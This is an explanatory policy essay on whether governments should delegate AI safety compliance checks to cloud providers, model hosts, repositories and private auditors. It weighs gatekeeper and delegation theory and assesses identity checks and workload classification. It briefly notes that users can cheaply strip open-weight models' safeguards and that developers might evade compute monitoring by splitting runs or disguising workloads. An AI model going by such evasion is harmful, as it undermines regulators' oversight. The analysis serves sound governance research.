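# Delegating AI safety checks to cloud providers and model hosts

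## What governments would delegate, and to whom

Under delegated checking, a government sets safety rules for AI developers and assigns part of the work of checking compliance to firms that already do business with those developers. The candidates are cloud providers, which rent developers the computers they use to train and run their models, and model hosts, which run other people's models or offer the files for download.

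Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used that figure for a reporting duty, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, noted that no developer had yet trained a model so large. A developer rents 30,000 AI chips from a cloud provider, trains for a hundred days and notifies nobody. The regulator cannot see this from outside, but the provider has billed the developer for 72 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, the training run used slightly more than 10^26 operations. The provider's billing records are the best evidence of the breach, but the law as described gives the provider no reason to look for the breach or report it.

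### Who sees what, and who can stop it

The developer is the firm or person that trains or modifies a model, and the safety rule binds the developer first. A compute provider supplies large amounts of computing hardware for AI, usually by renting it out as a cloud service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for using compute providers, and it counts companies that run data centres only for themselves as providers too. Otherwise a developer could avoid the scheme by describing its computing as internal. The proposal excludes services that offer customers a ready-made model.

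Model hosts include both serving hosts, which run a model on their own machines to answer customers' requests, and model repositories, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where users upload and download model files. One company may well fill several of these positions. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the firms that allocate clusters of chips for training also handle inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests.

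| Party | What it sees in ordinary business | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, test results and the model itself | Its own training run or release |
| Compute provider | Who pays, which chips they use, for how long, and how much network traffic passes | A customer's access to the hardware |
| Serving host | Which models it runs, who sends requests, and the requests and answers | An account, or a model on its own service |
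| Model repository | The uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Further downloads from its site |
| Regulator | What developers and others report | Unlawful conduct, by order or penalty, once it learns of it |

A compute provider can observe a broad range of activity, but in little detail. It can often guess what kind of job a customer is running without inspecting the code or data, because a cluster that serves a model to the public needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored locally. But the provider does not ordinarily look at the customer's code or data, so it can easily shut out a customer but has great difficulty shutting out a particular model. Heim, Fist and colleagues consider blocking a particular model impossible at present without looking directly at code or data.

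A host that serves a model to users could look for dangerous use directly, because requests and answers pass through its machines. But *Beyond Training* observes that checking each query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking each training run does not.

A repository's one good chance to act is before a model is downloaded. Removing the model's page afterward does not affect copies of its weights (its trained parameters) that people already have. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that developers of such open-weight models often cannot monitor use at all, and that malicious users can frequently remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power.

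### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator (R) that makes the rules and a target (T) that must follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary (I), through which the regulator works to change the target's behaviour. The intermediary can be a company, a campaign group or another public body, and its mandate may be formal or tacit. Airlines act as intermediaries when they verify passengers' identities and deny boarding under security law, and banks do so when they verify their customers and act against illicit flows of money. In the case above, the government is R, the cloud provider is I and the silent developer is T.

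Regulators usually bring in an intermediary because it has access to the target, expertise, independence, or a standing with the target that they lack. A compute provider has good access and expertise, since the machines are in its own buildings and its engineers already monitor their performance.

A provider may not be independent of the developer it checks. The developer pays the provider, and the two may also have commercial ties well beyond renting computing power. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Where a developer owns its data centres, the provider and the developer are the same company, which would have to check itself.

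Abbott and his co-authors use "capture" to mean that one party in such a system dominates another. The familiar kind is an industry gaining control of its regulator, but the three-party model allows for other kinds. A developer that cannot influence the government might still influence its cloud provider. The regulator would then receive baseless assurances, which is arguably worse than receiving none.

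### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues divide the work a provider could do into securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. A law could impose any of these tasks without the others, and they would require very different things of the provider.

Securing means protecting the customer, not checking on it. The provider guards the building, keeps firmware up to date, isolates customers from one another and defends the network to prevent theft of a model's weights, its training data or the methods behind it. Governments care about this because a thief is unlikely to follow the rules that bound the developer. Providers already do much of it for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues think today's measures are probably sufficient against opportunistic attackers if customers also secure their own layers of the system, but not against skilled and persistent ones.

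Record keeping means collecting and retaining high-level information about who the customers are and how much hardware they use. It requires no analysis. Providers already have much of this information because they need it for billing and managing their machines, so a legal duty would mainly specify what they must keep and ensure it is available when needed. These records can help governments follow broad trends in computing use. They can also link an account to a real legal entity and help investigators trace responsibility after an accident, even if the developer kept poor records.

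To verify, the provider actively compares what a customer has declared with what the customer is doing. In the opening case, the invoice may not be enough, because 72 million chip-hours could have gone into one very large model or into ten smaller ones, each under the threshold, and a developer under suspicion will presumably say it trained ten. In the scheme that Heim and colleagues sketch, the developer must tell the provider how it used the computing power, and the provider flags the case if the pattern of use does not match that account. They suggest spot checks for less risky activity, similar to selective tax audits, and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. A provider cannot at present establish which data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without inspecting the developer's code and data.

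Enforcement means restricting access to computing power. In the simplest version, the provider withholds the chips for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. This would have kept the developer that never notified the government from starting to train, if the provider had known what the chips were for. Milder measures include slowing a customer's computing or suspending one job while someone investigates.

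Heim and colleagues insist on separating enforcement from verification, although the two work best together. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence that it could not have gathered itself, or it might discover a breach and report it to prosecutors while the customer's machines keep running. The separation also has practical value because a lawful customer wrongly flagged by a check loses some time answering questions, but may lose a product if the provider shuts it down.

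None of the four roles requires the provider to tell the government anything, and the proposal treats reporting as a separate duty. A law that says only "providers shall monitor" therefore leaves open whether they must also report. The proposal suggests that in many cases providers should keep their records private and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For some events, such as a very large training run, the law might require them to report unprompted. In the opening case, if the provider only had to keep records, the regulator could use the invoices against the developer only if it already suspected enough to ask for them. Mandatory reporting would alert the regulator to the run regardless, but it would also reveal the large, lawful projects of every other customer above the threshold.

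Heim and colleagues say these roles are meant to complement rules on developers, not replace them. The roles depend on such rules, because a provider can ask for proof of notification only if the law requires developers to notify, and it can test a declaration only if somebody has had to make one.

Ball reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that control of computing power is an adequate framework for the coming years and would rather regulate frontier AI firms themselves. The safeguards he wants include checks of training data for security vulnerabilities, research on keeping models under control, and protection against users who try to talk a model out of its restrictions. He argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for these. A cloud provider might one day confirm that a developer had done some of them, but could not do them on the developer's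 behalf.

A scheme built around large cloud customers would also miss dangerous specialised models that need relatively little computing power. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training. A dangerous model of the same kind would use less than a thousandth of the computing power in the opening case. Rules that bind the developer directly do not depend on how much it spends on cloud computing.

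### Legal duties, private terms and private auditors

A provider can do much of this without any law. It could add conditions to its existing terms of service on how customers develop and use AI, and close the accounts of those who break them. In *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*, Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019) ask whether a legitimate authority has endorsed an intermediary's work and, separately, whether its procedures are written down. They study transnational private regulation, but both questions also apply to a provider's terms of service, which can be as detailed as a statute and still have no public authority behind them. The provider writes the terms and can change them, and it breaks no duty to the state if it overlooks a breach by its largest customer. Under legal delegation, the government decides what the provider must check and can penalise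 it for failing to do so.

There was a comparable case in the American AI chip market in November 2026, though its purpose was export control, not safety. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that the company had begun requiring its data-centre partners to provide 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join Nvidia's tracking system. A partner that refused would face a commercial penalty, the loss of its official status with Nvidia.

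The Commerce Department then issued its own rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters and data-centre operators now need a licence to use the chips it covers to give some companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Suppliers must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership, so the supplier checks the data centre and the data centre checks the customer. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Above the threshold, the rule legally required checks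 that suppliers could previously treat as a matter of business policy.

Governments can also license outsiders to examine developers. In Ball's proposal, private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers would join voluntarily and in return gain protection from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. Several certifying bodies would compete.

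A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would make outside review compulsory for the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, review each developer and its models regularly, and report any imminent risk of the kinds that the bill lists within 72 hours. The developers could pay these evaluators so long as the fee did not depend on the findings, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

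An auditor of this sort is also an intermediary in Abbott's sense, and its customer is the developer it audits, so it has the same problem with independence as the cloud provider. Unlike a provider with only billing and usage data, it can read test results and question engineers, and so judge whether a model is safe. But the silent developer would never have joined Ball's voluntary scheme, and a compulsory audit can begin only when somebody knows that the developer has trained a model large enough to fall under the law. The cloud provider has billing records of that training from the first month, and it controls the machines used for it.

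## Deciding whether to delegate: information, cost and risk

A cloud provider's billing records would expose a training run that a developer had not reported, but the provider makes its money from such developers. Before delegating a safety check to the provider, a government has to estimate how much the provider's knowledge would help and how far the provider's interests differ from its own. It also has to ask whether anyone else, including its own inspectors, could do the check better or for less money.

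### Weighing knowledge against bias

Political economists have a simple model of this choice, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied similar reasoning to the powers that the US Congress leaves to agencies.

Suppose the government must decide how strictly to check each customer, on a numerical scale. The right level depends on how dangerous the customer's work is. The provider knows the right level for each customer, but the government knows only the average across all customers. A customer's right level typically differs from that average by σ, the standard deviation. The government's loss from an error is the square of the error's size, so a miss of 4 points is four times as bad as a miss of 2.

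If the government decides alone, its best option is to apply the average to every customer. Its expected loss is the average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance, σ². If it delegates, the provider adjusts the check to each customer but sets it b points too low, because checks cost money and annoy customers. The government then loses b² on every customer. It should delegate when b² is less than σ².

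With σ = 3, the government's loss from deciding alone is 9. Delegating to a provider with b = 2 would reduce the loss to 4, so the government should delegate. With b = 4, the loss from delegating would be 16, so the government should keep the decision even though it knows less than the provider.

It can also set a legal minimum and let the provider check more strictly when the provider sees a reason to. Suppose half the customers need a strictness of 7 and the other half need 13, so the average is 10 and σ is 3.

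| Rule | Expected loss if b = 2 | Expected loss if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets 10 for everyone | 9 | 9 |
| Provider decides freely | 4 | 16 |
| Legal minimum of 7, discretion above it | 2 | 8 |

Without a legal minimum, a provider with b = 4 would choose 3 for the safer customers and 9 for the more dangerous ones. The minimum raises the 3 to 7, the government's ideal level, and doesn't change the 9. The government loses nothing on the safer customers and 16 on the more dangerous ones, an average of 8. In practice, the minimum might be a duty to verify every customer that rents more than a certain number of chips and to keep its usage records. The provider would then decide which customers to question more closely.

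This arrangement fails if the provider is too biased. In the example, once b passes about 4.2, the government's expected loss with a minimum of 7 exceeds 9, and it does best to raise the minimum to 10, which amounts to deciding alone. A minimum also doesn't restrain a provider that is too strict, perhaps one that drops lawful customers for fear of a fine. The government needs an upper limit to prevent that, such as a rule on when a provider may suspend an account.

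The most doubtful assumption here is that the provider knows the right answer. If its records leave some uncertainty, the government's expected loss from delegating is the remaining variance plus b². If b = 2 and the records reduce the variance from 9 to 3, that loss is 3 + 4 = 7, which is still less than the 9 the government would lose by deciding alone. If the records reduce the variance only to 6, the loss is 10 and the government should decide alone. Since a compute provider can learn the size of a training run from its records but not whether the model is safe, a government could sensibly delegate the measuring and judge safety itself.

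Principal-agent theory also typically assumes that the principal holds the ultimate bargaining power, as *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes in applying the theory to governments' own use of AI. This may not be true of cloud computing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure as a Regulatory Layer for AI?*, put the combined market share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft above 60 per cent. A government that depends on these companies for its own computing may find it hard to dictate terms to them.

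### Looking closer before blocking

A provider or host often starts with a suspicion and can pay to find out more. The delegation model leaves this out because it treats a check as a single adjustable quantity. The blog The Laboratorium (2023) presents an economic model of this situation for platforms that host users' content. The platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. It can remove the item, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain whether it is harmful.

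Suppose that leaving up a harmful item costs society 100, removing a harmless one costs 10, and an investigation costs 2. If the probability of harm is p, leaving the item up has an expected cost of 100p and removing it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). It is then best to leave the item up when p is below 2 per cent, remove it when p is above 80 per cent, and investigate when p is in between.

If an investigation cost more than about 9, it would never be worthwhile. The best policy would then be to remove every item with more than a 9 per cent chance of being harmful, although about ten in eleven of the items just above that line would be harmless. A compute provider faces this difficulty whenever billing and usage data cannot settle a question, because investigating further means reading the customer's code. The provider would also weigh the costs and benefits for itself, and might give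 little weight to public harm unless the law made it do so.

Kominers and Shapiro (2025), in *Robust Content Moderation*, model a moderator who can block, flag or alter a message between a sender and a receiver, but cannot control what the sender tries to send or what the receiver does with it. They find that the moderator can robustly change the outcome only by removing information, and they list AI filtering among the applications. If the result carries over to model repositories, a warning on a dangerous model's page would be much less dependable than refusing to host the model.

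Both models are about passing on content, and neither includes a government that must first decide whether to trust the intermediary. Lawyers have addressed that question more directly.

### Kraakman's conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* calls his work the most influential on the subject. Boatright (2007) condenses his conditions for imposing this liability to three: direct deterrence does not work, market incentives are inadequate, and legal rules can induce gatekeepers to deter misconduct reliably at low cost.

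Whether direct deterrence works depends more on the developer than on the intermediary. A large AI company has a known address, assets to lose and a reputation to protect, so a penalty can deter it if the regulator has a fair chance of finding the breach. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists foreign adversaries and anonymous bad actors among those who are hard to reach through ordinary legal enforcement. Such people could rent chips through a shell company, send requests to a serving host, or upload a file to a repository under an invented name. Kraakman's condition holds for them whichever of the three firms they use.

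Market incentives differ between the firms. A compute provider has good commercial reasons to stop customers who do not pay or who attack other customers, but hardly any to look for paying customers who have failed to notify the government. A serving host has somewhat more reason to act, because a scandal about a model's answers could damage its reputation. A repository gains from a large and varied catalogue, and it loses little by hosting a dangerous file unless advertisers, investors or the public object.

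Reliable deterrence at low cost is the hardest condition to satisfy. A compute provider can report usage at low cost. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to incidents with frontier models, points out that such reports would take no extra work. They would also be fairly reliable evidence of a run's size, but they would not deter anyone who can take the job to a less attentive provider.

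A serving host can catch misuse that a compute provider would never see, but it has to examine very many requests. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same problem in online marketplaces and social networks, where even a low error rate affects millions of transactions. If a host received a billion lawful requests a month and wrongly refused one in a thousand, it would refuse a million a month.

A repository can check each file once, when a user uploads it, which is far cheaper than checking repeatedly. But it then has to predict what strangers will do with the file. This is easy if someone has plainly built the model to produce sexual images of children. It is harder for a general model with its safeguards removed, because the repository would have to weigh a few dangerous users against many harmless ones without knowing any of them.

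Kraakman's conditions therefore support a duty on compute providers to report very large training runs, a duty on serving hosts to act on misuse they can recognise, and a narrower duty on repositories to refuse obviously dangerous files. They do not support making any of the three responsible for the safety of a developer's model.

Even a gatekeeper that meets these conditions may not be worth using. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with the wrongdoer's own liability, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to prove to sceptical policymakers that it does. His gatekeepers are law firms, investment banks and accountants, which depend financially on the clients they must watch and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.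 A cloud provider with one enormous AI customer depends on that customer in the same way.

Tuch nevertheless supports a milder scheme by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, who took the idea from money-laundering law. The scheme would require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator, but not to stop the client. The low threshold makes it harder for a gatekeeper to ignore warning signs until the evidence is overwhelming. It also suits a compute provider, which may notice that a customer's usage resembles a huge training run without being able to prove it. Gatekeepers that report would receive immunity from liability. Tuch sees a dilemma here, because broad immunity would weaken their reason to keep checking after reporting, while narrow immunity would leave reporting as one more burden.

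A developer may have several gatekeepers, for example if it rents from two clouds and publishes through a repository. If each cloud runs half of a training job, neither may see anything above the threshold. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers*, which deals with securities fraud, criticises earlier theory for treating the gatekeeper as a single firm when several usually work on a transaction and depend on one another. It proposes that gatekeepers collaborate with one another as well as with regulators, because some suspicions arise only after they pool what they know.

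### Finding the least-cost avoider

Another test, from the economics of accidents, assigns responsibility for a harm to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply and effectively. A ladder manufacturer, for example, can usually make a ladder safer at less cost than thousands of buyers can. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a formal model of AI agents' access to online platforms, recommends much the same principle, though it does not derive a unique liability rule. It would apply the principle to wrongful blocking too, holding platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and for refusing one without giving logged reasons.

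The test is hard to apply. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions was cheapest.

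Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, published by Lawfare, tries to make the test more systematic for harmful content on social media. He says the data for a quantitative answer do not exist, so he asks six qualitative questions about each layer of the internet. The questions are shortened below, with the answers that seem to fit each of the three kinds of AI intermediary.

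| Rosenzweig's question | Compute provider | Serving host | Model repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | Knows the size of a job, little of its purpose | Can read requests and answers | Has the file, but not its later uses |
| Who has good ways to avoid the harm? | Can stop a training run | Can refuse a request or close an account | Can refuse a file before anyone downloads it |
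| Who can use its knowledge efficiently? | Can measure usage from existing records | Must examine every request | Checks once per upload, but testing is laborious |
| Who would restrict the least lawful activity? | May halt all of a customer's work | May lose only one lawful request | May deprive every user of a file |
| Who can make others change their behaviour? | Has strong influence where large clusters are scarce | Has less, if other hosts run the same model | Has little, if the uploader can use another site |
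| Who can act precisely? | Has blunt tools | Has the most precise tools | Can single out a file, but not its users |

Rosenzweig finds web hosting companies "attractive, but imperfect" as moderators. They deal directly with their customers and know something about what those customers publish, but they would have to build a moderation system from scratch. There are also many hosts, so a customer removed by one can move to another, whether the removal was wrong or justified. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to users to make them load faster, do badly on his test because a site that loses its network becomes slower but stays online.

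A compute provider is better placed than a delivery network in this respect, because a training run stops when it loses its chips. A few companies also dominate the compute market, unlike the market of Rosenzweig's web hosts, so a developer that loses access to one of them has fewer alternatives. This makes cutting off access more effective against an offender, but also more damaging to a customer that did nothing wrong. Concentration therefore strengthens the case for using providers as enforcers only to the extent that their checks are accurate.

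Who is best placed to prevent a harm also depends on the harm. The compute provider is probably the least-cost avoider of an undeclared training run, because it can detect one from records it already keeps. When a user asks a hosted model to help with a crime, the serving host is the better candidate. When the model has a flaw, the developer can do most of what either could, at lower cost. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly argue that online platforms are poorly placed to prevent harms when they lack the necessary information or cannot make the necessary judgement reliably at scale.

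The same test can lead to quite different policies. Rosenzweig uses it to argue for shifting much of the responsibility from social media companies to others, including cloud services. *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* uses it to conclude that users are usually the least-cost avoiders and that platforms only sometimes are. A legislature that cites the test without comparing actual costs has not yet justified its choice.

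### Why rules far upstream are blunt

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into stages, from chip makers to users, with cloud providers second. They see several advantages in intervening at the cloud stage, besides the usage records that providers already keep. The largest providers are headquartered in the United States, which gives American legislators an unusual degree of control. A provider can also cut off access immediately, as a bank can freeze an account, whereas a restriction on chip sales takes time to affect anyone's work.

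There are also serious drawbacks. A cloud rule depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power, and better algorithms may reduce that need. Customers may move to providers elsewhere. Close tracking could expose training techniques that developers treat as trade secrets. Officials with the power to cut off computing could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

Another problem is bluntness, which Curl and Rozenshtein attribute to upstream rules in general, including those on chips and training data. The further a firm is from the eventual use of a model, the less it knows about the context. Detailed knowledge of virology might help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A cloud provider that sees only chip activity cannot tell the two projects apart, and if it is required to stop risky biology, it may well stop both.

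Upstream rules work better for harms that can be recognised without context. A duty to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations is deliberately designed this way. It is breached when a run of that size goes unreported, so the provider does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Downstream firms can judge context better, but Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this requires monitoring individual uses, which may be impractical at scale and may fall to firms without the resources or incentive to do it well.

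### A few providers or many inspections

The financial argument for delegation is that one provider can check many developers with the same staff and software. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as public enforcers, describes this kind of arrangement as promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that bad design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

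This invented example shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose 200 firms rent enough computing power to train a model above the legal threshold, and 20 of them do so, but the regulator does not know which. It can inspect all 200 at $500,000 each. Or five cloud providers can check their customers at $50,000 per customer, and the regulator can inspect only the firms they flag. Each provider spends $4 million on a checking system, and the regulator spends $2 million supervising each provider. The providers find all 20 firms but also flag ten others by mistake, and each of those ten loses $1 million through delay.

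| Cost | Regulator inspects everyone | Providers check first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections by the regulator | $100 million | $15 million |
| Building and supervising five checking systems | None | $30 million |
| Providers' checks on customers | None | $10 million |
| Losses of firms flagged by mistake | None | $10 million |
| Total | $100 million | $65 million |

Delegation saves $35 million here, but the saving depends on the number of firms and the number of false positives. If the proportions stay the same, the two methods cost the same at about 92 firms, while at 20 firms direct inspection would cost $10 million and delegation more than three times as much. Each extra false positive adds $1.5 million in delay and inspection, so the saving disappears if the providers wrongly flag 34 firms instead of ten.

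Delegation would also look cheaper to a finance ministry than it is, because government budgets would include only the $25 million that the regulator spends on inspections and supervision. Providers and their customers would bear the other $40 million of the $65 million cost.

Heim and colleagues expect the burden to be modest because their scheme targets frontier AI, where a workload may cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This narrow scope spares most cloud customers, but it also leaves providers with fewer firms over which to spread the cost of a checking system. A regulator could probably name most frontier developers without help, so the best reason to use providers at the frontier is that they might find a developer the regulator doesn't know about.

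### The case for regulating developers directly

A regulator that deals directly with the developer avoids the provider's bias and ignorance. It can demand test results, question the engineers and order changes to the model. *Deployment Corrections* explains that in an emergency a developer can restrict particular features, for instance by releasing a limited version of its model, while a compute provider may be able to remove the model from use but cannot adjust what it does. If a fault affects one capability, the developer can restrict that capability and keep the service working for hospitals and businesses, which would lose it if the provider removed the model.

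There are also few leading developers, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate because the agency has fewer firms to monitor and those firms have more capacity to comply. The regulator can set the standard and review the results while the developer's own specialists carry out the tests. If a few dozen inspectors could cover every company that matters, hiring them would cost less than compulsory cloud surveillance.

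This case is persuasive for developers the government already knows about, provided the government has an agency able to do the work. Curl and Rozenshtein caution that rules may go unenforced if the agency does not exist or lacks money. They also cite a criminology finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Direct regulation offers little certainty of punishment where the regulator depends on what developers choose to disclose, and Heim and colleagues note that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report. Inspectors could compare the developer's account with a provider's usage records at little extra cost.

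### The case for private auditors

Governments may lack the skill to inspect AI developers. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. But if governments leave the technical standards to industry, private companies make choices about risk and fairness that elected bodies should make.

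Hadfield and Clark propose creating an industry of licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private bodies that could show they achieved them, and audit those bodies afterwards. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed body, whereas in Ball's scheme they could decline. The regulators would compete to develop better methods. One that oversaw banks, for example, might use machine learning to sample their transactions and test their AI systems automatically. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that would be a customer of such regulators.

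An auditor of this kind would judge a model's safety better than a cloud provider would, but a regulated company that could choose its auditor might prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits of outcomes to prevent this. That seems workable where the outcome is frequent and measurable, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank approves. It is much harder with a rare catastrophe, because an auditor might do poor work for years before any outcome revealed it.

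Experience with other outside experts gives some reason for concern. *Compliance Gatekeepers* finds that the specialists companies hire to improve their legal compliance fall well short of expectations. It recommends that enforcers give companies credit for using these specialists only if the specialists face a meaningful threat of liability, or if their work is at least transparent.

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues more broadly against relying on private bodies. He was responding to SB 813, a Californian bill for a voluntary scheme much like Ball's. He compares the private bodies it would license to the credit rating agencies that gave very risky loans good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and whose failures were scrutinized only after the damage was done. He also doubts that the threat of a lawsuit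 would restrain developers who believe they are about to transform human history.

Leicht's complaint that private governance acts too late applies most clearly to a voluntary scheme with a liability shield. A licensed regulator with continuous access to a developer could act earlier, though it would still need the state's backing if the developer refused to stop. Leicht also worries that officials who leave the technical work to outsiders may gradually lose the ability to understand it, a concern that applies to cloud providers as much as to auditors. He would accept private governance only if the state also seriously expanded its own expertise. Without that expertise, a government could not estimate a provider's bias or the quality of its information, so it would have no sound basis for deciding what to delegate.

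## Checks a cloud provider can make on training runs

A compute provider can check who a customer is, what kind of job the customer is running, how much computing power the job has used, and which code and data went into it. Heim and colleagues assessed all four checks in 2024, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Check | Data it needs | Do providers already collect it? | Feasibility in 2024 |
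|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, identity documents, payment details, login locations | Yes, but customers can fake much of it | Likely, with a rigorous process for large customers |
| Workload classification | Chips rented, power draw, network traffic, how busy each chip is | Mostly; some providers also record data from individual machines | Likely, for very large training and inference jobs |
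| Compute accounting | Chips rented, hours of use, share of peak speed achieved | Yes, for the basic estimate | Feasible by several methods |
| Verification of code or data | The customer's code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not possible without reading the customer's files |

Most of the new evidence concerns workload classification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an April review of the field, rated billing records as ready to use, but classification as ready only where customers cooperate. According to the review, nobody had systematically tested classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Three studies had done so by the end of October.

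### Who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those banks run, on customers who rent large amounts of AI computing. The provider would identify the company, its key personnel and all its beneficial owners. The definition of a beneficial owner comes from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and covers any individual who, directly or indirectly, exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If five investors each own a fifth of a company, none of them reaches 25 per cent, so the provider has to find out whether any of them exercises substantial control.

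Providers already hold customers' names, tax numbers, bank details and often government identity documents, but a determined customer can falsify these. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use neural networks to produce convincing photos of fake identity cards. They recommend borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Doing this for every cloud account would be far too expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars can cover the cost of a proper investigation.

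*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes what such an investigation might contain. The paper is mainly about companies that sell chips abroad, but the procedure would be much the same for a cloud provider. The seller collects the buyer's ownership structure with shareholding percentages, the names of its executives and directors, and how it intends to use the chips. The seller then screens these names against US government lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. Commercial software can do the screening, but it will miss connections that aren't in its database.

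Two researchers rate the effectiveness of enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks as medium, meaning they give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can get round them. They give a low rating to a simpler check, which compares the customer's declared use with its known line of business. This might catch a small biology laboratory that rents an implausible number of chips, but not a front company whose stated business would justify the order. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement and do not come from trials.

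Avellar and Grunewald also regard KYC as a screen before the sale that is unsuitable for continuous monitoring. Egan and Heim's scheme partly addresses this, because the provider would recheck customers when a new contract took them over the threshold or when they bought far more computing than their stated project needed.

The more basic limitation is that a correctly identified customer can still break the rules. The silent developer in the opening case may well have rented its chips under its own name and passed every identity check. The check is still useful because it ties later evidence to a company the regulator can penalise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines KYC before access with reviews of computing logs afterwards.

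### What kind of job the customer is running

The simplest way to classify a job is to look at what the customer ordered. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network, and keeps them for months, may well be training a large model. Customers cannot easily falsify this information, since the provider allocates the chips. But the same cluster could serve a popular chatbot or train a dozen smaller models.

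The provider needs readings from the machines to distinguish these uses. During large-scale training, chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has divided the work among them. The provider can write rules to recognise these patterns or train a classifier to recognise them from labelled examples. The providers Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often already collected such readings to understand customers' jobs and improve their services.

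Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95 per cent for such classifiers, as does Ansari. The figure comes from 2022 work by Weiss and colleagues, which used recordings from a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled recordings, which include processor use, memory use and chip temperature over time. There are more than 17,000 recordings from 3,430 jobs, because a job that ran on several chips produced several recordings.

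Every labelled job ran one of ten neural network models, so a classifier trained on this data learns to distinguish one network from another. Its accuracy at that task is weak evidence of how well it can tell whether an unknown job is training at all. Ansari's summary, that the classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, therefore seems overstated.

Heim and colleagues have three reservations about this figure and similar results. Researchers mostly produced the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those a provider's customers would use. The studies covered only a few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when an error leads a provider to report a lawful customer to the regulator.

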